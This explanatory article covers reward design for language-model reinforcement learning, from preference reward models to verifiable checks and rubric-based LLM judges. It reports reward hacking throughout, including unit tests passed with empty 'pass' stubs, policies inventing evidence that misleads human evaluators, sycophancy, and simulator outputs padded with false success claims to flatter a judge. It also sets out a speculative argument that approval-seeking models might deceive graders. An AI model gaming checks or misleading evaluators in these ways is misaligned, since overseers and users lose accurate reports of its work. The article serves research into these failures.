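# Rubric rewards and language-model judges in reinforcement learning: between preference training and verifiable rewards

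## How do preference rewards and verifiable rewards differ?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward that rates the attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers apply this method to a language model after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate example answers. By then the model can write a plausible reply to almost any prompt, and reinforcement learning changes which plausible replies it tends to write.

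Reinforcement learning for language models has mostly used two kinds of reward, both of which work with the same training loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that imitates people's preferences between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check with a definite right answer, such as comparing the response with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

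### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the better-scored responses more probable and those of the worse-scored ones less probable. This repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

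Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply good answers for the policy to copy, because the reward only scores what the policy has already produced. The policy can therefore find solutions that no one demonstrated, as well as unforeseen tricks for earning reward.

### Rewards from preferences

RLHF begins with pairs of responses to the same prompt. Someone picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Although the "H" stands for "human", a language model often makes the choice. In *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged each response's ratings, took the top response as the preferred one, and drew the rejected one at random from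 the rest.

Labels of this kind cover only the pairs that someone compared. To score any new response on its own, developers train a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer puts out a single number, r. They fit it with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

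The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first of two responses is 50% if their scores are equal and 88% if the first scores 2 points higher. Training minimizes a loss, which for one label is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so no score on this scale means "correct". A high score means labellers would probably have preferred this response to the alternatives, for whatever reasons.

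The policy then trains to raise its score, with a deduction for straying:

average of r(response) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from the start of this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it is under the reference, that logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.05 the penalty lowers the response's reward by about 0.12 points.

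The KL penalty exists because a reward model scores text unreliably when it is unlike anything in the model's training pairs, and a policy trained to maximise the score without restraint ends up producing such text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the penalty as the standard remedy for this overoptimisation. However, it discourages good changes to the policy as well as bad ones.

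### Rewards from checks

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3*. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that checked whether the response was correct, returning 10 if it passed and 0 otherwise. (Most later work uses 1 and 0.) Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K, which holds grade-school math word problems, and MATH, which holds competition math problems. The other half were instructions with constraints that code can test, such as a length limit. For GSM8K problems, the program compared the last number in the response with the answer on file.

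The report acknowledges that other researchers had already trained models using answer matching and the results of running code. Lambert and colleagues named the practice and showed that it fits into the training of a general-purpose assistant. The gains were modest. Their 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while their 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5.

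Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported far larger gains. DeepSeek skipped the stage of imitating example answers and trained a base model directly on checks. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, it ran the code against a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. A second reward, weighted equally with the one for accuracy, was for putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. No one graded the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trusted the reward enough to let the policy move far from where it began, setting β at 0.001 and replacing the reference with the current policy every 400 steps.

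The KL penalty is still useful when the check is sound, because an answer key for arithmetic doesn't measure the rest of what an assistant does. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β and let the policy drift further, its average score across all their benchmarks usually fell, even though every reward still came from a program.

### How a score becomes an update

A raw reward does not tell the optimiser much. A score of 0.7 is good if the policy usually gets 0.4 on that prompt and poor if it usually gets 0.9. Some baseline is necessary. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used, trains a further network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become the usual choice for training on checks. GRPO draws a group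 of responses to the same prompt and lets the group serve as its own baseline:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A response's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the mean for responses sampled from the same prompt. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the result. A cap on how much one update can change a token's probability helps prevent excessively large updates.

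In a group of eight responses, suppose each accepted response gets a reward of 1 and each rejected one gets 0. If the grader accepts one response, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted response has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the grader accepts six, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each accepted response has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.463, or about 0.54.

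| Accepted, of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response | Weight of the whole group's update (even split = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | 66% |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 | 87% |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 100% |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 | 87% |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 | 66% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0% |

(These advantages use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven. The population version, which divides by eight, gives 2.65 and 0.58 in place of 2.47 and 0.54.)

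A lone success among eight responses gets a large advantage for two reasons. Its reward is far above the low average, and the difference is divided by a standard deviation that is small because the other seven rewards are identical. Subtracting the average alone would give the lone success 0.875 and each success in a group with six 0.25, a ratio of 3.5. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the ratio to about 4.6. A lone success has an even larger advantage in a larger group, reaching 3.75 among the 16 responses that DeepSeek drew per question for R1.

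The last column of the table follows a different pattern. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, the weight of the whole group's update equals the group's standard deviation, which is highest when half the responses are right. So although a rare success receives the largest push per response, its prompt moves the policy less than a prompt with an even split would. Groups whose responses are all right or all wrong contribute nothing. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight.

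Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation of a question's rewards at all. Dividing unintentionally gives some questions more weight than others, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a "question-level difficulty bias". The paper's variant of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, drops the division.

The formula uses only the rewards, so it cannot correct a grader's mistakes. If the grader correctly rejects seven wrong answers but mistakenly accepts an eighth, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct answer would. The division also removes the scale of graded scores. Eight scores between 0.70 and 0.72 produce the same advantages as eight scores spread in the same proportions between 0 and 1. When responses are nearly equal in quality, noise in the grader's scores can therefore determine which of them the optimiser reinforces.

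GRPO works with either kind of reward. *DeepSeekMath*, the first paper to use GRPO, took its scores from a learned reward model, while Lambert and colleagues used PPO to train on program checks. The algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices, and the source determines which bad outputs can still earn a high reward.

### Judges, rubrics and proxies

Three other kinds of grader fall between the learned score and the program, and all of them use a language model that produces a verdict by writing or reading text.

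A judge is any language model whose verdict serves as a reward or a score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which a single judge's verdicts varied with the order of the responses, their length, and the random seed.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good response, often specific to one prompt. A judge applies the criteria one by one or all together, and the combined result is the rubric reward. Rubric rewards extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

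A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often with reasoning, before it gives a score, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model outputs only a score.

With any grader, the reward is a proxy, a quantity that people optimise in place of the one they want. Suppose a call centre's owner wants callers' problems solved but pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour, and some staff start hanging up on difficult callers. Calls per hour is the proxy reward. Hanging up is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy without improving what it stands for, or while harming it. A policy can come to do the same by chance. If one response in a group happens to use a similar shortcut and the grader scores it well, the training loop makes that shortcut more common.

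### The contrast in 2024 and 2025

A reward model trained on preferences can score almost any kind of response, because people can compare two condolence letters or two holiday plans as readily as two proofs. However, its scores are easy to exploit. Verifiable rewards come from checks that cover far fewer tasks but are harder to exploit. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes the difference as teaching taste against a learned judge versus teaching judgment against a program.

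DeepSeek used both kinds of reward in a single training run. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It had no program that could score general helpfulness, so it trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference reward only for the last 400 because longer exposure risked reward hacking. Over that stage, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Arena-Hard score may be inflated because the training reward closely resembled the benchmark. The reward model's labels came from another DeepSeek model that compared responses using Arena-Hard's own prompt format.

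Lambert and colleagues found a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. On GSM8K, the program check alone did better than the check combined with a reward model's scores.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, the hard part of learning from preference rewards is estimating what people want from noisy and conflicting labels, while with verifiable rewards it is finding any success when rewards are rare. The review treats the two methods as complements because verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

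People close to the work in 2025 knew that models could game automatic checks. Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution*, a July 2025 podcast interview with Nathan Lambert, mentions models that get through unit tests by inserting Python's "pass", a statement that does nothing, where the real logic should go. The prevailing view was still that deterministic signals were more reliable, but that too few tasks had one. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit the longer training goes on.

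Judges and rubrics seemed to offer a way to check work that can't be compared with an answer key. A judge can read an essay, a medical answer, or a proof in an unexpected form and return a verdict that resembles the result of a check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such rewards still "remain proxy objectives". The question is whether a judge's reward stays reliable under training, as an answer key does, or becomes unreliable, as a preference score does.

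## What did critics say goes wrong when a model is trained on learned preferences?

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers raised five main objections to RLHF. A policy trained too hard against a reward model gets worse (overoptimisation). The policy picks up surface features that raters like. It gets better at persuading people with limited time or knowledge, without being right more often. A single score can't represent people who disagree. Finally, a policy trained on approval may learn to pursue it as a goal.

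Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave the broadest critique in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better data or methods could fix it within RLHF, and fundamental if fixing it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They acknowledge that this distinction is not sharp. They also credit RLHF with advantages, because people can judge behaviour they could not demonstrate and a learned reward can be harder to hack than a hand-written one.

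A problem that is fundamental to RLHF may still affect its replacements, because a judge's score is a proxy too.

### Overoptimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, keeping a tenth for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

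They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. KL divergence from the original policy measures how far either method has gone. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R followed two curves:

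best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The original policy's average score is set to zero. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at distance d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

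Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxy reward models, because β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew while α stayed nearly the same. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

Random error in the proxy does not explain the downturn. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the score would be real, and quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. A grader's average accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be during training.

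The same study contains most of the standard replies. Developers can use larger reward models, collect more labels, and stop training before the peak, while the policy is still better than at the start. They can also gather fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. If they do this k times, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same. The KL penalty helped less than is commonly believed. In this setup it worked like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

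Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so removing that model does not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealised form of that law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

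Because a model supplied the gold labels, these experiments can't show how far labellers' choices differ from what is good for them. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

### Surface features

A reward model learns whatever separates preferred from rejected responses in its data. That includes traits such as length, formatting and agreement with the user, which may correlate with quality without being part of it.

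In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer responses. They used three datasets: web questions with human labels, technical questions ranked by upvotes, and synthetic dialogues. On the web questions, RLHF raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230. To control for length, they sorted responses into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on the web questions, compared with 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions.

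They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On web questions, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, nearly matching the 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models imitating human raters judged these comparisons, and they may themselves favour longer responses. But such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight responses gave longer text than the length-trained policy and won only 48% of the time.

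Agreement with the user is harder to measure. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human preference data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also predicted that a response would be chosen.

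Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive response that agreed with the misconception outscored a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because they had picked each agreeing response from 4,096 candidates for its high score on a similar preference model.

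The effect on trained models was mixed. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' errors more often as reinforcement learning progressed, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began. Best-of-n selection with the same preference model reduced some forms of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) later examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. This implicates post-training, but not necessarily preference optimisation, because post-training also includes imitation of example answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evaluations record where sycophancy occurs without identifying its cause.

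The usual reply is that better data and better reward models can remove such biases. Casper and colleagues partly agree, since they consider evaluators' biases tractable through better selection and training. Singhal and colleagues had only partial success in reducing length bias. Tripling the KL penalty shortened responses to web questions to 120 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. Rescaling the rewards shortened them almost as much and won 49% of comparisons, but it did worse on the other two datasets. Balancing the preference data by length left the web-question reward model barely better than chance.

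### Persuasion of limited evaluators

Even a reward model that imitated its raters perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. If raters can't spot an error in a response, that response earns as much reward as a correct one. Casper and colleagues classify mistakes caused by haste or inattention as tractable, but they classify the possibility of misleading evaluators as a fundamental problem because no one can fully overcome human fallibility.

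Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The study compared responses from before and after RLHF. The false-positive rate here is the share of wrong responses that people accepted, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF.

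| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading; reward model fitted to general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading; reward model fitted to human judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming; two simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained policy invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

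For the programming task, Wen and colleagues used the two easiest tests for each problem as the reward. They had too few human labels to train a reward model, and they had noticed that their evaluators relied on a few simple tests. This weak check produced the same pattern as a learned preference score. When they trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the policy's errors misled people far less often.

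Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. It left the passage out of the reward model's input and shortened the policy's copy so much that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model, and the reward hacking disappeared. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either.

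Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where they found milder truncation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their result weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this behaviour by default. It also suggests that giving the policy and the grader enough information for correct answers to be rewarded could remedy the problem. The problem may remain on tasks where no one can give the grader that information or the grader can't use it.

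### One score for people who disagree

Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. A standard reward model treats the remaining disagreement as noise.

If 70% of labellers prefer response A and 30% prefer response B, the Bradley–Terry formula sets r(A) − r(B) to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. It would give the same result if every labeller were nearly indifferent and chose A 70% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether a minority objects strongly or nobody cares much.

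Optimisation then amplifies the majority's preference. Exactly maximising the RLHF objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), which is more than 20 million when β is 0.05. Actual training stops well short of that optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction.

Casper and colleagues list this problem as fundamental, but in their survey's appendix they call it a limitation of AI alignment in general. They describe partial remedies, such as modelling evaluators separately, tuning models to individuals, and combining preferences by rules other than majority vote. Replacing the raters with a language-model judge would pass the choice of whose standards count to whoever trains the judge or writes its rubric, although a rubric at least puts the standards in writing.

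### Learning to aim at approval

The most speculative objection is that training on approval could produce a policy that pursues approval as a goal. A policy can also write long, flattering or misleading answers without pursuing any goal. Sharma and colleagues trace a version of this worry about approval to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra, who argued that such training could reward outputs that appeal to evaluators but are flawed.

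Critics argue that on most training prompts, helping the user and pleasing the grader call for the same response, so the reward can't distinguish the two aims. When the grader makes a mistake, they say, the aims call for different responses and a policy that aims to please the grader scores higher, so training favours that aim. A policy with that aim would behave well as long as graders could check its work, but might deceive them or interfere with the reward when they could not. Two of the premises come from Casper and colleagues, who argue that reward models reflect human approval rather than human benefit, and that a policy can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards if that goal coincides with the right one during training.

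The argument assumes that the policy can predict the grader's mistakes, and that those mistakes are common enough in training to matter. Its weakest assumption is that training produces one general aim that carries over to new situations, rather than a collection of separate habits. Wen and colleagues found that incorrect programs passed evaluators' tests that the policy had never seen, so the policy may have learned to anticipate its evaluators. However, those tests resembled the simple ones used in training, so a habit of satisfying simple tests would explain the result equally well. Gao and colleagues thought that their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might fail for stronger ones. Researchers have since tested for reward-seeking directly.

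Better graders help somewhat, because what they approve of then differs less often from what is beneficial. Training on a wider range of situations also helps, though Casper and colleagues note that no finite sample covers everything a policy will meet in deployment. A KL limit offers less protection because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a small, well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

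### What would count as a return under a judge?

A judge could make occasional mistakes without making any of these objections apply again. Most of the objections concern changes that training causes, so a single measure of the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses can't settle them.

| Objection | Evidence that it has returned |
|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | The judge's scores keep rising while an independent measure of quality, such as expert grading, falls. |
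| Surface features | Changing only a response's length, formatting or agreement with the user changes its score, and training makes the rewarded trait more common. |
| Persuasion of limited evaluators | On prompts that the policy gets wrong both before and after training, the judge accepts more of the later answers. |
| One score for people who disagree | Where informed people are divided, the judge consistently sides with one group, and training makes the policy's answers more uniform. |
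| Learning to aim at approval | The policy changes its behaviour to suit what it believes the grader wants, against the user's wishes and on tasks unlike those in training. |

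## Where do language-model graders enter training that is called verifiable?

Training that developers describe as verifiable often uses a language model for some of the grading. The model may check whether an answer matches the key, judge whether a response follows an instruction that code can't test, or select examples for the training data. How far the objections to RLHF apply to this training depends on how much is left to the model's judgment.

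### Five graders in order of judgment

Graders differ in how much of the grading standard is fixed before the policy answers. Suppose the question is how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres, and the reference answer is 2.02 seconds.

A program check compares the number in the response with the reference answer. A response of "about two seconds" fails unless the programmer allowed for it, and grading requires no further judgment once the program is written.

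A reference-based judge compares the response with the answer on file and decides whether they agree. It can accept answers that a simple program would reject, such as "about two seconds" or the unsimplified expression √(40/9.81). This requires little knowledge of physics, but the judge must decide how much rounding to allow.

If the prompt asks instead for an explanation suited to a school class, there is no single correct answer to compare the response against. A rubric can still list yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response gives a time between 2.0 and 2.1 seconds, mentions that the calculation ignores air resistance, and is simple enough for a 12-year-old to follow. The last criterion leaves far more to the judge's discretion than the first.

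Open scoring uses no list of criteria. The judge reads the question and the response and returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, with the criteria and their weights left up to the judge. A scalar reward model, the usual grader in RLHF, has even less guidance because it learns from preference labels alone, without a written description of what to look for.

| Grader | Where knowledge of the right answer sits | When human judgment enters | What an outsider can audit |
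|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | In an answer key or test suite | Before training, when someone writes the key or the tests | The code and the key; anyone can rerun the check and get the same verdict |
| Reference-based judge | In the answer key; the judge supplies the comparison | Before training, in the key and in the judge's instructions | The key, the instructions and each accepted or rejected pair |
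| Rubric with yes-or-no criteria | Partly in the criteria, partly in the judge's own knowledge | When someone writes or approves the criteria and their weights | The criteria, the weights and the ruling on each criterion |
| Open scoring by a judge | In the judge's parameters | In the judge's earlier training and in the wording of its prompt | The prompt and any written reasoning, but not the standard behind the score |
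| Scalar reward model | In the reward model's parameters | When labellers compare responses | The labels and the scores, without reasons |

The last column assumes that the developer publishes these materials. It also makes rubrics look slightly better than they are, because a language model often writes the criteria, and human judgment then enters only through whatever that model worked from.

Real graders fall between categories. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions with several kinds of judge. One judge read a full rubric but returned a single score from 1 to 10, which left the weighting of the criteria to the judge. Another saw a reference answer and also gave a score from 1 to 10. A written standard therefore doesn't necessarily determine the score, even when the judge sees it.

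*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, uses a similar scale borrowed from educational testing. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into propositions that are true or false. The survey treats holistic rubrics as a precursor of rubrics proper.

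The ordering is about judgment, not accuracy. A narrow scorer can beat a general judge on the task it was built for and lose badly on a neighbouring one. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on picking which of two translations people had rated higher. Like the graders in the bottom row, the metric is a trained scorer that returns only a number. On hard pairs translated from English into Chinese, it picked the right one 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. From Chinese into English, the metric scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%.

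### Forerunners

Language models were judging responses against written standards before the term RLVR existed. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gave a language model a written principle and two responses, and asked which response fitted the principle better. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labeled helpfulness. The choices went into training a preference model, and that model's scores were the reward. Anyone could read the principles, but they affected the policy only through an ordinary scalar reward model, which had the usual weaknesses of such models.

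OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) applied the written standard more directly in training the policy. OpenAI broke the behaviour it wanted into short propositions about a response, for example that a refusal contains an apology or that its tone is judgmental. A language model estimated whether each proposition was true, and OpenAI added a weighted sum of those estimates to the score from a conventional reward model. Chen and colleagues class these propositions as an atomic rubric. The term "rule-based" can mislead readers of later papers, because OpenAI's "rules" are sentences that a language model applies, whereas the "rule-based" rewards in DeepSeek's reports are programs.

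In deliberative alignment, a method from 2024, OpenAI trained its reasoning models to recall its safety policies and think through how they applied. During reinforcement learning, a language-model judge that was given the relevant policies scored the models' responses. OpenAI hid the models' reasoning from the judge so that training would not reward reasoning written to raise the judge's score.

All of this concerned safety, where there is no answer key. Mathematics and code seemed to need no judge, and DeepSeek deliberately kept learned graders out of training on them. One reason was the reward hacking it had seen. It also wanted to avoid having to retrain the reward model, the standard response to overoptimisation, because retraining takes extra computing power and complicates the whole pipeline, according to its January 2025 report on R1.

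R1's training still used a language-model judge on some reasoning tasks. When DeepSeek collected worked examples for a later round of imitation, it added problems that its programs couldn't grade. For some of these, it gave its V3 model the correct answer and the policy's answer and asked it to judge the policy's answer. This reference-based judge helped select the examples the model would imitate, but it supplied no reward for reasoning during reinforcement learning.

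### What laboratories have disclosed since

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its Kimi team gives mathematics and competition coding as typical verifiable tasks, and a research report as one that people usually view as non-verifiable. Yet the part of K2's training that Moonshot calls its gym of verifiable rewards used judges in at least three places. Code checked whether responses followed instructions about length or style, but a judge assessed whether they followed instructions that needed interpretation, and a further check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. A trained judge checked responses sentence by sentence for factual claims that the supplied text didn't support. In safety training, a judge used a rubric for each task to decide whether an adversarial prompt had worked.

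So "verifiable" in K2 covers at least three rows of the table. The extra check for false claims of compliance also suggests that a language model grades some of the instructions, since a program can check a 100-word limit by counting, whatever the response claims.

K2 graded its own responses to creative writing prompts and open questions. The model wrote several responses, and a copy acting as critic compared them in pairs using several rubrics. Some rubrics set out the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and some came from human annotators for particular kinds of prompt. Unless Moonshot made a criterion mandatory, the critic could weigh it against its own learned preferences, so the grading was close to open scoring despite the written criteria.

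Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning with the results of program checks on the policy's latest outputs. This resembles retraining a reward model on fresh labels, except that the labels come from programs and cost little. Moonshot argues that a critic that keeps learning to tell right from wrong on checkable problems will also judge better where nothing can be checked. That is a reasonable hope for tasks that depend on careful reasoning, but it is less obvious why practice on algebra should teach a critic which of two short stories is better. K2 scored 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0, against 72.8% for the best of the rivals Moonshot listed, but this can't settle the question because a language model judges that benchmark too.

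*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses programs and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, as DeepSeek did for R1. For other tasks, it replaces scalar reward models with prompts that come with rubrics and a generative reward model, which reasons in text before scoring. The policy itself serves as this reward model, so reinforcement learning improves its writing and judging at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations.

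DeepSeek says the resulting scores are highly robust because the model's reasoning ability now informs its judging. Using the same network to write and grade removes a problem that Gao and colleagues documented, in which a frozen reward model has to score text that is less and less like its training data. But if the model doesn't recognise an error in its own writing, it won't lower its score for it, and there is no second model that might catch the error.

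These rewards also shaped the released V4 only indirectly. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with its own rewards, and then trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model had written. This step, called on-policy distillation, replaced the mixed reinforcement learning at the end of training for earlier DeepSeek models. To find out which grader shaped a given behavior in V4, an auditor would first have to trace the behavior through a specialist.

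According to Gehrmann, *Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 report, also treats rubrics as important in post-training. Gehrmann describes a language model that scores outputs against the rubrics and is used alongside learned reward models.

### A judge and a program in one reward

Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed the proportions of its mixture, which is rare and lets readers see what each part can do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates a computer. Given an AI agent's command, it predicts what a terminal, a search engine or a phone screen would show next. Developers can train agents in the simulation instead of on real machines.

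The reward for a prediction has two sources. A judge rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average is multiplied by five to give a score from 5 to 25. For part of the data, a program also tests the prediction and returns either 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's and the program's scores in a 9:1 ratio and calls the program an "objective anchor" against reward hacking.

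If 9:1 gives the weights in an average, passing the program's test adds 2.5 points, and raising the judge's rating by one step on one dimension adds 0.9. There are 20 such steps between the worst rating and the best, and any three of them outweigh the test. A policy could therefore fail the test every time and still more than make up the lost points by flattering the judge into rating it one step higher on each of three dimensions.

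Policies learned to raise the judge's score without making the simulation more accurate. Some predictions included remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and others repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These surface features are much like the length and agreeableness that preference models reward, but are fitted to the judge instead.

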